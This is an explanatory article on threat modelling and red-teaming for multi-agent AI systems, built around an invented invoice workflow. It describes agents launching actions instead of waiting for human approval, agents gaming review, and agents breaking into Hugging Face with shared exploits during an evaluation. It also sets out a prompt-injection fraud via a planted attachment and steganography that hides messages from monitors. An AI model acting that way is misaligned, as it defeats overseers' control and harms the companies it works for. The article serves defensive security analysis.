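# Threat modelling for multi-agent AI systems: finding the risks that single-agent red-teaming misses

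## Agents, threat models and red-team coverage

Threat modelling is a computer security practice in which the people responsible for a system work out what could go wrong and what they will do about it, preferably before testing or release. Multi-agent AI systems are a fairly new subject for it. In these systems, several programs, each built around a language model, exchange messages, share files and take actions such as sending email or moving money, with little supervision. Their interactions can cause harm even if each program passes its own tests.

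Developers often look for weaknesses in a system by red-teaming it, or deliberately trying to make it fail. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), work on agent safety has so far concentrated on the individual agent. The question of how much this focus misses became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation.

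### Agents and the links between them

An agent is a language model with tools and a goal that chooses its own actions over many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, observes the result and repeats. Their report, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, is the full study that the department commissioned from Gradient Institute. Software called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back. Other software, called the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, memory and services. By this definition, a chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent, nor is a fixed script that calls a language model at one step. The loop makes an agent awkward to test because each action depends on the result of the previous one.

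Developers can build approval checkpoints into the harness. These help set the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do before a person must approve, correct or even see its actions.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that affect one another through messages or shared resources. Reid and colleagues count each running copy of the same design as a separate agent, because each has its own context (the text available to the model at that moment). A company that runs fifty copies of one assistant on the same folder therefore has a multi-agent system, even if nobody intended to build one.

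The simplest link between agents is a direct message, which may be free text or a form with fixed fields. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent in a plain sentence for a trip to Sydney but leaves out the departure city. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket departing from the wrong airport. A form with an empty departure field would have made the agent ask for the missing city.

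Agents also delegate work. An orchestrator is an agent or program that assigns work to other agents and collects their results, as some coding assistants do when they start several worker agents on parts of one job. Delegated work comes with a claim to authority, and the receiving agent tends to assume that the sender had the right to request it.

Agents are linked more loosely by shared state, which is anything that one agent can write and another can read, such as memory, files, databases and caches. One agent can affect another through it without sending a message, and often there is no record of who wrote the data. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes a public experiment in which several agents shared a file system. One agent hallucinated a contact list and asked another to use it. The second agent created an empty file whose name implied 93 contacts, and the rest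 of the group concluded that a real list had been corrupted. They put all their effort into recovering it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. A shared resource is an unintended channel when agents use it to exchange messages but nobody designed it for that.

Two open standards cover much of the technical side of these links. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets applications built on language models connect to outside tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets independent agents find one another, delegate tasks and return results.

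Neither the Model Context Protocol (MCP) nor A2A makes a system safe by itself. Under the MCP specification, users should consent before any tool runs, but the protocol cannot enforce this, so the duty falls on whoever builds the application. The version announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) also dropped the protocol's own record of a session. A server that needs to remember something between calls can instead give the model an identifier, which the model passes back with its next request. This is easier to run at scale, but part of the system's memory now passes through the model, where other text may interfere with it. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that A2A treats the agent at the other end as opaque, so the caller sees a card describing that agent, a task number and the task's stages, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. A tester who controls only the calling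 side has the same limited view.

It is unclear how common deliberately connected agents are. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms, including insurers, financial companies and online marketplaces, and found that few had designed agents to coordinate. Their agents were more likely to interact by accident through shared documents, calendars or code. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) reports that A2A is in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile phones, and that more than 150 organisations support it. The foundation hosts the protocol and has an interest in its adoption, while the consultation covered a limited group of firms, so both accounts may be accurate. Accidental interactions are probably more troublesome for threat modelling, because system diagrams don't show them.

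### An invoice workflow

The table illustrates the terms with an invented workflow in which four agents handle a company's supplier invoices.

| Agent | Tools | Permissions | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Supplier mailbox; attachment reader | Reads and answers supplier email; sends requests to the records and payments agents | No access to bank data or the payment system |
| Records | Supplier database, including bank account numbers | Reads and edits every entry; answers questions from the other agents | No contact with anyone outside the company |
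| Payments | Accounting software; the bank's payment interface | Prepares payments; sends them after approval | Cannot edit supplier records or approve a payment |
| Reviewer | Payment queue; read-only view of invoices and supplier records | Approves or rejects payments | Cannot prepare or send a payment, or edit records |
| All four | Shared notes file | Read, add, change and delete notes | None |

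An ordinary invoice arrives by email. The intake agent extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, leaves a note and messages the payments agent. The payments agent asks the records agent for the account number and prepares the payment. The reviewer agent compares the payment with the invoice and the supplier record and approves it, and the payments agent sends the money. If a supplier reports a change of bank details, the intake agent passes the request to the records agent. There is no orchestrator. A finance officer can read the logs and stop the workflow, but no person approves an ordinary payment.

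The payments agent has a low autonomy setting because it cannot send anything without approval. But the approval comes from another agent, so system autonomy, meaning how far the whole workflow acts without a person, is much higher than that setting suggests.

A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts of a system that should not fully trust each other. The workflow has an obvious one where outside email reaches the intake agent and a less obvious one at the notes file. Messages connect four of the six possible pairs of agents, but the notes file connects all six, so text from a stranger's email can reach the reviewer agent without anyone sending it there.

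Suppose an impostor asks for a change of bank details and attaches a document that tells its reader to record that the company has confirmed the new account by telephone. This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text placed in its input as an instruction. The intake agent writes the false note. The records agent receives the request, finds the note and updates the account number. At the next invoice, the payments agent uses the number on file, and the reviewer agent finds that the payment matches the record. The money goes to the impostor, although only the intake agent has plainly malfunctioned. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy, in which a party without a permission gets a party that has it to act on its behalf.

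The system can fail without an attacker. The intake agent could misread a genuine email and write the same note by mistake. If all four agents run on the same model, one misleading document may mislead both the intake agent and the reviewer agent. This would be a correlated failure, in which many agents fail in the same way at once because they share a model, a prompt or an environment. Over some weeks, the payments agent might also start marking its notes "already checked" because payments with that mark pass more quickly, while the reviewer agent checks them less and less. This would be emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that nobody specified and that does not appear when each agent runs alone.

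### What a threat model does

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, whose action or what accident could cause it, how it could happen, and what harm could result. Teams usually build one by answering four questions: what they are working on, what can go wrong, what they will do about it, and whether they did that well enough. These questions appear in the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners.

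For the invoice workflow, the answer to the opening question is a diagram of the agents, their tools and every route by which one agent can influence another, including the notes file. Asking what can go wrong produces entries such as "an impostor uses a false note to get a supplier's account number replaced, and the company pays the wrong person". Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, lists mitigating, eliminating, accepting and transferring the risk as possible responses. The company could have a person telephone the supplier before any change of account, remove the records agent's power to edit account numbers, tolerate the loss on very small invoices, or insure against it.

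Red-teaming supplies much of the evidence for answering the last question. This is also the question whose wording differs. The manifesto asks about a "good enough" job, while Shostack, one of the fifteen people who wrote it, prefers "a good job" because a team can hardly tell in advance what will be enough.

According to the Threat Modeling Manifesto, the threats a team identifies inform its later decisions about design and testing. In red-teaming, those threats determine which parts the testers may attack, what access the imagined attacker starts with, and what result counts as harm. The definition of harm strongly affects the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted attacks that produce that harm. If the invoice team defines harm as money reaching the wrong account, an attack that plants a false note but triggers no payment counts as failed, even though the note remains in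 the file.

This narrowing is deliberate. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* argues that starting from the architecture lets a team concentrate on the systems that matter most, instead of responding to whatever "random" problems a penetration test finds. But a risk missing from the threat model seldom gets tested. Nobody builds the environment in which it could occur or decides what evidence would reveal it, and if it appears in the logs by chance, the person reading them may take it for noise. Inventive testers do find unlisted problems, but a team can't rely on that when planning its tests.

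Risks that lie between agents are especially likely to be missed, partly because of how organisations divide the work. Shostack advises each team to model the part it is working on. He warns against asking "What are we building?" because the question implies analysing the whole system and reopening old decisions. Ideally, he says, the teams would work together to find threats to the whole system. But he is wary of searching for "compositional threats", which are visible only at the level of the larger system, because the team can act on a smaller share of the findings as the scope widens.

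This is a sensible way to save work on ordinary software with stable interfaces, but it could fail badly in the invoice workflow. One team might model the intake agent well and another the payments agent, while both leave out the notes file, which belongs to neither. Reid and colleagues argue for testing the assembled system, and they have the stronger case for agents that share state. One workable way to address Shostack's worry about unusable findings is to keep the separate models and make a named person responsible for another that covers only the links and the shared state.

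Even a careful threat model will be incomplete. Reid and colleagues point out that conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before anyone approves the system, and no such list exists for an agent that can choose its own steps.

### Three meanings of coverage

Coverage is the share of relevant conditions, routes or failure types that a set of tests has exercised. People use the word for at least three measurements, and a high figure for one implies little about the others.

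Component coverage is the share of agents, models and tools that have had a component test, which examines one of them with the rest of the system absent or simulated. If the invoice team tests all four agents this way, its component coverage for agents is 100%, even though no agent has yet read a note that another agent wrote.

Threat coverage is the share of threats in the threat model that have at least one test. If a team lists 20 threats and has tests for 18, its coverage is 90%. The measure's weakness is that the team writes the list itself. Failing to think of the notes file doesn't lower the team's score, and deleting an untested threat raises it.

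Condition coverage is the share of possible combinations of circumstances that the tests have exercised. Take five circumstances in the invoice workflow:

- the sender is a known supplier, a new supplier or an impostor
- the notes file is empty, accurate, out of date or false
- the supplier record is correct, out of date or missing
- the amount is ordinary or unusually large
- the reviewer agent's queue is short or long

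These give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 combinations. Four well-chosen tests can include every item on the list at least once, but they cover only 4 of the 144 combinations, or just under 3%. The impostor's fraud requires an impostor and a false note in the same run, and a test plan can include both items without ever combining them.

Measuring condition coverage properly requires system tests, in which all the agents run together with their real prompts, tools, permissions and shared resources. The number of runs needed grows quickly. Reid and colleagues note that the possible states of a multi-agent system multiply as agents are added, and that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run. Testing each of the 144 combinations 20 times takes 2,880 runs. Adding one more circumstance with two possible values, such as whether the agents share a model,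 doubles that to 5,760.

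## Theory: why safe components do not guarantee a safe system

The number of combinations to test is a practical obstacle, and a team with more money can run more tests. But there is also a logical obstacle, which remains even if every component test is thorough and every agent passes.

In a component test, the tester decides what the agent reads. A tester might give the payments agent 200 invoices, some of them strange, and check what it does with each. In the running workflow, the payments agent mostly reads what the other agents have written, which depends on what they have read. The agents therefore determine one another's inputs. If the payments agent receives a note that no tester thought of, its test results are a poor guide to what it will do next. Its response then becomes another agent's input, and after a few rounds the workflow can be in a state that no component test covered.

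A tester could narrow this gap by trying many more notes and messages. But even a tester who tried every possible input on each agent would miss some harms, because those harms consist of what several agents do together, and each agent's part can pass its own test.

### A leak with no faulty agent

In the invoice workflow, the records agent holds the suppliers' bank account numbers, and the intake agent answers the suppliers' emails. One tester checks whether the records agent can send data outside the company and finds that it can't. Another checks whether the intake agent reveals confidential data and finds that it holds none. Both agents pass, and both results are correct.

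Then a stranger writes to the supplier mailbox, claims to work in a supplier's accounts department and asks which account number the company has on file. The intake agent doesn't have the number, so it requests it from the records agent. The records agent's functions include answering other agents' queries, so it sends the number. The intake agent includes it in the reply to the stranger. Neither agent has exceeded its permissions, and the email contained no hidden instruction.

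*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that two agents can together reach a forbidden capability that neither can reach alone. The smallest case needs three capabilities and one rule, under which the first two together produce the third. For example, if one agent can read account numbers and another can email outsiders, together they can disclose account numbers to outsiders. A diagram in which each arrow runs from one capability to one other cannot represent this rule, because neither capability leads to disclosure by itself.

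The paper concludes that validating components separately before joining them does not formally guarantee safety. That leaves open how often joined systems are unsafe. The paper also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem, which is true only of components designed in isolation. A records agent that withheld account numbers from the intake agent would stop this leak, but its designer would have to know what the intake agent can do.

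### The older result on noninterference

Computer security researchers encountered a subtler form of the problem in the 1980s while working on computers shared by people with different security clearances. One requirement for such computers is noninterference, which means that nothing low-clearance users see should depend on what high-clearance users do. Zakinthinos and Lee (1997) suggest, as an example of such a policy, that low-clearance users should be unable to determine which inputs have come from high-clearance users.

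Two machines that each meet this requirement may not meet it after an engineer connects them. McCullough began the work on this problem in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and continued it in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988).

A standard illustration uses two machines that handle secret messages. Each sends a random number of secret messages, counts those it has sent and received, and at some point publicly announces whether the total is odd or even. Someone who hears "odd" from one machine learns nothing about whether it received a secret message, because the messages it sent could have produced either answer.

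Now suppose the machines are connected so that each sends all its secret messages to the other. People with clearance can send messages only to the first machine, and both machines announce at the same moment. A message between the machines adds one to both totals, so the totals can differ only by the number of messages the first machine received from outside. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", a listener without clearance knows that at least one secret message arrived from outside, even though each machine still works exactly as it did alone.

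The leak depends on messages going both ways. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback, that is, when nothing a machine sends can come back to affect it. They also gave a way to connect machines with feedback that preserves noninterference. McCullough's own solution, in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990), was a different requirement called restrictiveness, which a system satisfies if every machine in it does. Agents constantly ask one another questions and act on the answers, so the theorem about composition without feedback seldom applies to them.

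The leak of bank details is a simpler problem than the one McCullough identified, because careful labelling would have caught it. A noninterference analysis would treat the intake agent as an outsider, since it may email whatever it knows to a stranger, and the records agent would then fail its own test as soon as it answered the intake agent. McCullough's result is more worrying because it applies to components that an analyst has labelled correctly and checked against a sensible requirement.

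McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, notes that information-flow properties of this kind fall outside the domain of safety and liveness properties. An analyst can check a safety or liveness property, such as "no payment leaves without approval", from a complete log of one run. To detect the odd-or-even leak, the analyst has to compare that run with the other runs that could have happened.

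### Two agents that would each wait for approval

McCullough's machines have no goals, but when agents do have goals, connecting them can also change what each has reason to do. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, study this effect on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off.

They build on a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). An agent can act at once, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. It is unsure how much good or harm the action would do. The person knows, and tends to choose well, so an unsure agent gains by waiting. Agrawal and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it expects at least as much value from waiting as from either alternative. Suppose its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and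 let β measure how erratically the person chooses. The agent is then corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

If σ and β are both 1, the agent waits when μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. It is confident enough to act without asking when μ is above 0.5, and it switches itself off when μ is below −0.5.

The new model has two agents and one human overseer. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. Both receive the same payoff but have different beliefs about it. These beliefs are fixed, and each agent knows the other's. An agent is individually corrigible if it would wait when the other has switched itself off, which is in effect a mathematical component test. For the pair to be corrigible, mutual waiting must be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by changing only its own choice. There must also be no equilibrium in which an agent would do better by not waiting.

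In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign under one marketing manager. Acting means launching a campaign without going through the manager. If both campaigns run, they split the budget 40/60, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with σ and β again equal to 1. The table gives the payoff each agent expects, with agent 1's first.

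| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other agent is off, each agent slightly prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), so both pass the individual test. When both are on and agent 2 waits, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by waiting (0.39), because if it also waited, the manager might run only agent 2's campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also prefers launching (0.10) to waiting (0.03). The only equilibrium in the table is for both to launch, although each agent estimates that it would do better if both waited.

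Agrawal and colleagues prove that the single-agent condition applies to the value agent 1's campaign adds when the other campaign is running anyway. In the example, this added value has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The limit on the mean therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.16, and agent 1's mean is well above it.

If the joint value is the sum of the separate values, agents that are corrigible alone are also corrigible together, however many there are. But a small departure from the sum is enough to break this. For example, if acting together brings a bonus of 0.15, an agent with a mean value of 0.4 adds 0.55 by acting when the other acts, so it no longer waits.

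An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues has a simpler case, in which two nations' AI systems face the same cyber threat. Each system gets 6 if both wait and 3 if both act. A system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the result depends on what each system expects the other to do, which a component test doesn't measure.

These models are not forecasts of how language-model agents will behave, because such agents don't reliably choose the option with the highest expected value, and some of the margins in the advertising example are only a hundredth or two. Agrawal and colleagues also accept that communication or taking turns could make the failure milder or worse. Still, they have shown that even if each agent defers to people when alone, a tester cannot infer that the group will.

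### The case for a separate discipline

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that securing groups of agents should be a field of its own because each existing field covers only part of the problem. Cryptographers know how to compute and reach agreement among parties that don't trust one another, but their methods do not cover open-ended conversation in natural language. Network scientists can study how failures spread, but their tools do not model an attacker. Research on AI security has mostly examined one model at a time.

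According to the paper, safe agents can form an unsafe system partly because they hold private information and partly because networks can amplify small disturbances. Shared state also contributes, since agents need it to coordinate and attackers can use it. Information can also leak in derived form. For example, an agent with access to sensitive data may write a summary from which an agent with fewer permissions can reconstruct what the access controls were protecting. In the invoice workflow, a note that a supplier "has moved to the same bank as last year's fraud case" would reveal confidential information even though it contains no account numbers.

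Monitoring can also fail, because agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text, a technique called steganography. Some schemes leave no statistical trace for an observer to find. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues conclude that in some systems nobody could detect harmful coordination even by reading every message. Their list of threats is deliberately anticipatory, so it includes some that are possible in principle but have not yet been widely observed.

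The claim that the security problem is "structurally different from anything preceding it" goes too far, because McCullough showed in the 1980s that secure components can combine into an insecure system. The difference now is that nobody can specify exactly what an agent will accept and send when it reads free text and chooses its own next step, as an engineer could for McCullough's machines. The older repairs depend on such specifications. That is a good reason for new research, though a new field would do well to start from the earlier theorems on composition.

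### How numbers change a small risk

These arguments establish that a bad outcome is possible. Its likelihood depends heavily on how many agents there are and how they are connected. Suppose that in each run an agent has a 0.1% chance of discovering some harmful trick, such as a way round the approval step. If p is this chance and n is the number of independent runs, the chance of at least one discovery is

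1 − (1 − p)^n

If a trick appears in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 2% in 20 test runs and about 70% in 1,200 runs (1 − 0.999^1200). A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing it needs about 3,000 runs. A company can therefore test an agent honestly, see nothing, and meet the problem soon after running it at scale.

If the 1,200 agents work in isolation, an average of 1.2 find the trick. If they share discoveries, all of them have it once one agent finds it. The chance that at least one agent finds the trick is 70% in both cases, but sharing raises the average number of agents that have it from 1.2 to about 840.

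Sharing makes an even bigger difference when the harm requires two discoveries. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per run and neither makes the other easier. An isolated agent has a one-in-a-million chance of making both, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents does so is about 0.12%. If the agents share, different agents can make the two discoveries. Each discovery has about a 70% chance of turning up somewhere in the group, so the chance that both do is about 49%.

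The limited evidence fits this distinction. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI's agents used exploits shared by other agents in the attack on Hugging Face and might have failed without them. He also cites results from Anthropic in which groups of agents found about as many software vulnerabilities as individual agents that processed the same amount of text. His explanation is that independent agents can find a flaw confined to one piece of code, while a real attack benefits more from combining findings.

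The calculation changes again if failures are correlated, as they often are when every run uses the same model and prompt. The table compares four arrangements of 1,200 runs. In each, a tester who examined one agent alone under randomly chosen conditions would measure a failure rate of 0.1%.

| Arrangement | Chance that any agent is affected | Average number affected | Usual number affected, if any |
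|---|---|---|---|
| Runs are independent | 70% | 1.2 | 1 or 2 |
| Agents share every discovery | 70% | about 840 | 1,200 |
| A trigger is present 1% of the time and then affects each agent with a 10% chance | 1% | 1.2 | about 120 |
| A trigger is present 0.1% of the time and then affects every agent | 0.1% | 1.2 | 1,200 |

Repeated runs give evidence only about the conditions they cover. If a failure is triggered by a misleading document in a shared folder, a tester could make 3,000 runs without that document, find nothing and wrongly conclude that failures occur in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

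Correlated errors also weaken checks. If the intake agent and the reviewer agent each independently miss a forged document 5% of the time, both miss it in 0.25% of cases. If they share a model and make identical mistakes, both miss it in 5% of cases, and the reviewer agent catches nothing the intake agent missed. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with a different model from the one the group uses, ideally from a different model family.

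### When safety does compose

Engineers routinely build safe systems from tested parts. Assume-guarantee reasoning formalises how they can do this. Each part has a contract under which its outputs will meet certain guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. An analyst then checks that the parts' combined guarantees satisfy every assumption. The argument risks being circular when two parts each rely on the other's guarantees. Analysts usually avoid this by reasoning one time step at a time, showing that if every part has met its guarantees so far, every part will meet them at the next step.

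One requirement might be that no account number from the supplier database leaves the company by email. Only the intake agent sends email, so the requirement holds if no such number reaches that agent. The other three agents can all see account numbers, so each must keep them out of its messages to the intake agent and out of the notes file. If the analyst leaves the notes file out of the model, the proof is valid for the model but doesn't rule out a leak through that file in the real system.

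A promise also needs something to enforce it. An instruction in the records agent's prompt is weak, because a well-written request may persuade the model to make an exception. Ordinary software between the agents is stronger, because persuasion doesn't affect it. For example, a filter can remove any account number listed in the database from messages and notes before the intake agent sees them.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe CaMeL, a more ambitious design along these lines that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. One language model turns the user's trusted request into a plan written as a program. A separate model reads untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks in AgentDojo, a test suite for such attacks,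 with comparable performance on the tasks. But it works less well when the right next step depends on what the untrusted material contains, for example when an email could be an invoice, a complaint or a change of bank details. Extending this protection to multi-agent infrastructure is still an open problem.

The two sides are closer on this point than they first appear. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves recommend limits on permissions, resources and shared state that restrict the worst possible harm even when an attack goes undetected. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work on the governance of AI agents, similarly argues that regulation should rely on gates and permissions outside the agent, because nobody can assure a shutdown from inside it.

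External enforcement works well for requirements that a program can check at a definite point. It can hold every payment above a set amount until a person approves it, let only one role edit account numbers, or cap total daily spending. The cap has to apply to the whole workflow, because four agents that each stay within a £10,000 limit can together spend £40,000.

Leaks are harder to stop because a filter that can detect an account number may miss one that an agent has spelled out in words, and will certainly miss a revealing summary. The company could treat everything written by an agent that has seen bank data as confidential, but this would block much of the workflow's useful communication.

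Other requirements depend on meaning or judgement, and permissions alone do little to enforce them. Access rules cannot ensure that a note is true or that a reviewer agent is careful, and they cannot prevent two agents with the same model from making the same mistake. In the impostor's fraud, every agent stayed within its permissions while the company paid the wrong person. A team can sometimes turn a question of meaning into one that software can check. If only the finance officer's login can mark a change of account as confirmed by telephone, the records agent no longer has to judge whether a note is true.

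A threat model can list, for every link between agents, what the receiving agent assumes and what enforces that assumption. The team needs a system test for any assumption that nothing enforces. The invoice workflow has at least one, because the reviewer agent assumes that the supplier record is correct and no software outside the models ensures that it is.

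## How autonomy levels change the threat model

When no software enforces what one agent assumes about another, a person may still catch a false assumption, but how often depends on how much autonomy the company allows the agents. A threat model written for a closely supervised agent therefore goes out of date when supervision is relaxed, even if the agent's model, prompt and tools stay the same.

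### Scales of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before there were language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. For agents it adopts a newer scale with five levels, named after the part the user plays. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, set them out as follows:

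- L1, operator: the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request
- L2, collaborator: both plan and act, and the user can take over the agent's work at any time
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for knowledge and preferences
- L4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action
- L5, observer: the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control

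An agent's autonomy level here depends only on how closely it is supervised. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has low autonomy, while an agent that runs unattended all day has high autonomy, even if its only tool is a calculator and it can do very little.

In May 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which reduces the five levels to four degrees of human involvement. The framework adds the agent's instructions as a separate influence on autonomy, since an agent that must follow a detailed procedure decides less than one told to use its judgement. It distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", the range of actions that an agent's tools and permissions allow. In IMDA's risk assessment, more autonomy makes an error more likely, while the scope and reversibility of the agent's actions affect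 how much damage the error does.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale based on an agent's authority to act. An agent at A0 may only observe, and at A1 it may also analyse and propose. At A2 it may take consequential actions after approval, at A3 it may take them on its own within set bounds, and at A4 it may also delegate authority to other agents. The paper does not claim that these levels are universal.

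According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), an older scale by Morris and colleagues (2023) links higher autonomy to progress towards general intelligence. This link between autonomy and capability is a poor guide for threat modelling, because a company can give a weak model a high level of autonomy. A team should record capability separately, since it affects which routes an agent can discover.

The scales give different answers for the same agent. The table places the payments agent on each of them, approximately, under three settings.

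| Setting | User's role | Human involvement (IMDA's terms) | Authority to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every payment | L4, approver | Agent and human collaborate | A2 |
| A person approves payments above £5,000 | L4, approver | Agent operates, human approves | A3 up to £5,000, A2 above |
| A person reads a weekly report | L5, observer | Agent operates, human observes | A3 |

The scale based on the user's role doesn't distinguish between approving every payment and approving only the large ones, though a person could see ten times as many payments in the first case. Besides the autonomy level, a threat model should therefore state who approves which actions, what that person sees at the time, and how soon anyone sees the actions that didn't need approval.

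### What each increase adds

At L1, a person usually sees a mistake at the next step. An L2 agent works on its own tasks while the user is busy elsewhere, so it may take several actions based on a mistake before anyone notices. L3 agents plan over longer periods, which often requires memory that lasts beyond a session. An L4 agent makes most decisions itself, including whether an action is consequential enough to need approval, and Feng and colleagues warn that it may misjudge this. When an L5 agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying or finds a way round, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

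Delegation and speed can increase at any of these levels. For example, an agent that waits for approval of its final result may have started fifty worker agents to produce it.

| Addition | New entry in the threat model | Test |
|---|---|---|
| More steps between human checks | An early error spreads through later actions | Plant one wrong account number and count the actions that rely on it before a person sees it |
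| Persistent memory | A false note from one session misleads a later one | Plant a note, restart the agents, and check their behaviour days later and after the note's deletion |
| Self-chosen subgoals | The agent reaches its goal by a permitted route that nobody intended | Block the normal route, for example by disabling the bank interface, and log everything the agent tries |
| Power to create or instruct agents | New agents escape limits set for the original | Have an agent start several workers, then check their permissions, their combined spending and whether they stop when it stops |
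| Action faster than people can respond | Harm accumulates before anyone can intervene | Start a harmless loop without warning the staff and measure the time and number of actions until it stops |

Some capabilities that come with greater autonomy are riskier in combination. For example, a false note can do more harm if an agent both retains it and passes it to every worker it starts than if the note is discarded overnight.

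### The payments agent under three settings

Suppose the company makes 200 payments a week, and the 20 that exceed £5,000 account for 80% of the money. Suppose also that an impostor has already got a supplier's account number replaced.

When the finance officer approves every payment, the impostor's best approach is to exploit lapses in the officer's attention. A fraudulent payment looks like the other 199 because the account number on the approval screen matches the altered supplier record. The tester should put altered payments at different positions in the queue and record how many the officer rejects. The tester should also repeat the test with a screen that shows the account number changed last week, since the display may affect how many the officer catches more than the officer's diligence does.

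If the officer approves only payments above £5,000, the impostor can choose a supplier with small invoices or split a large invoice into several. Tests should include invoices just under the limit, groups of smaller invoices that together exceed it, and invoices in another currency. Another agent may also be able to alter the amount that decides whether a payment needs approval.

With a weekly report, no payment waits for approval, and money may leave up to seven days before anyone reads about it. The threat model now has to include the report, because if the payments agent writes it, one fault can both misdirect a payment and leave it out of the report. A tester can send a wrong payment on a Monday and measure how long the officer takes to find it and how much of the money the bank can still recover.

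These settings can't simply be ranked by safety. A company that requires approval for payments above £5,000 but produces no report never looks at 180 of its 200 payments. A report would give somebody a chance to notice them.

### When the reviewer agent replaces the person

Now suppose the officer has been approving every payment and the company gives that job to the reviewer agent. The payments agent still prepares each payment and waits for approval. It stays at L4 because the user in Feng and colleagues' scale can be a person or another AI. Strictly, their user is whoever made the request, so the reviewer agent takes over only the approving part of that role. The payments agent can also stay at A2, which allows "equivalent external confirmation" in place of human approval. The reviewer agent has little freedom, since it can only approve or reject. But a stranger's email can now lead to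 a bank transfer without a person seeing any of the steps.

The change removed the only point on the route to the bank where a person had to act. This raises the system's autonomy, but an inventory that lists one autonomy level per agent will not show it. A team can find it by tracing each route from an untrusted input to an action that is hard to reverse, and marking every point where a person must act.

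Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body certifies the highest level at which an agent operates with given tools in a given environment. They suggest that developers of multi-agent systems could use these certificates to learn how other people's agents behave. In the invoice workflow, however, the payments agent could renew its L4 certificate after the officer leaves, because it behaves as it did before, and only a certificate for the whole workflow would record the difference.

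Anthropic has made a similar substitution on a large scale in its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask the user before each action by default. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that, from 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans would instead send each action to an automated classifier, which blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Whether this makes the agent much less safe depends on how well users were checking its actions before.

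### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. Half of all Claude Code turns, meaning stretches of work between stops, lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes by early January, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, but later shortened somewhat. Turn length did not jump when new models came out, which suggests that capability alone did not cause the rise and supports treating autonomy as something people choose.

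Experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% for those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic interprets the increase in both autonomy and interruptions as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but interruptions reflect only the problems users noticed, not those they missed.

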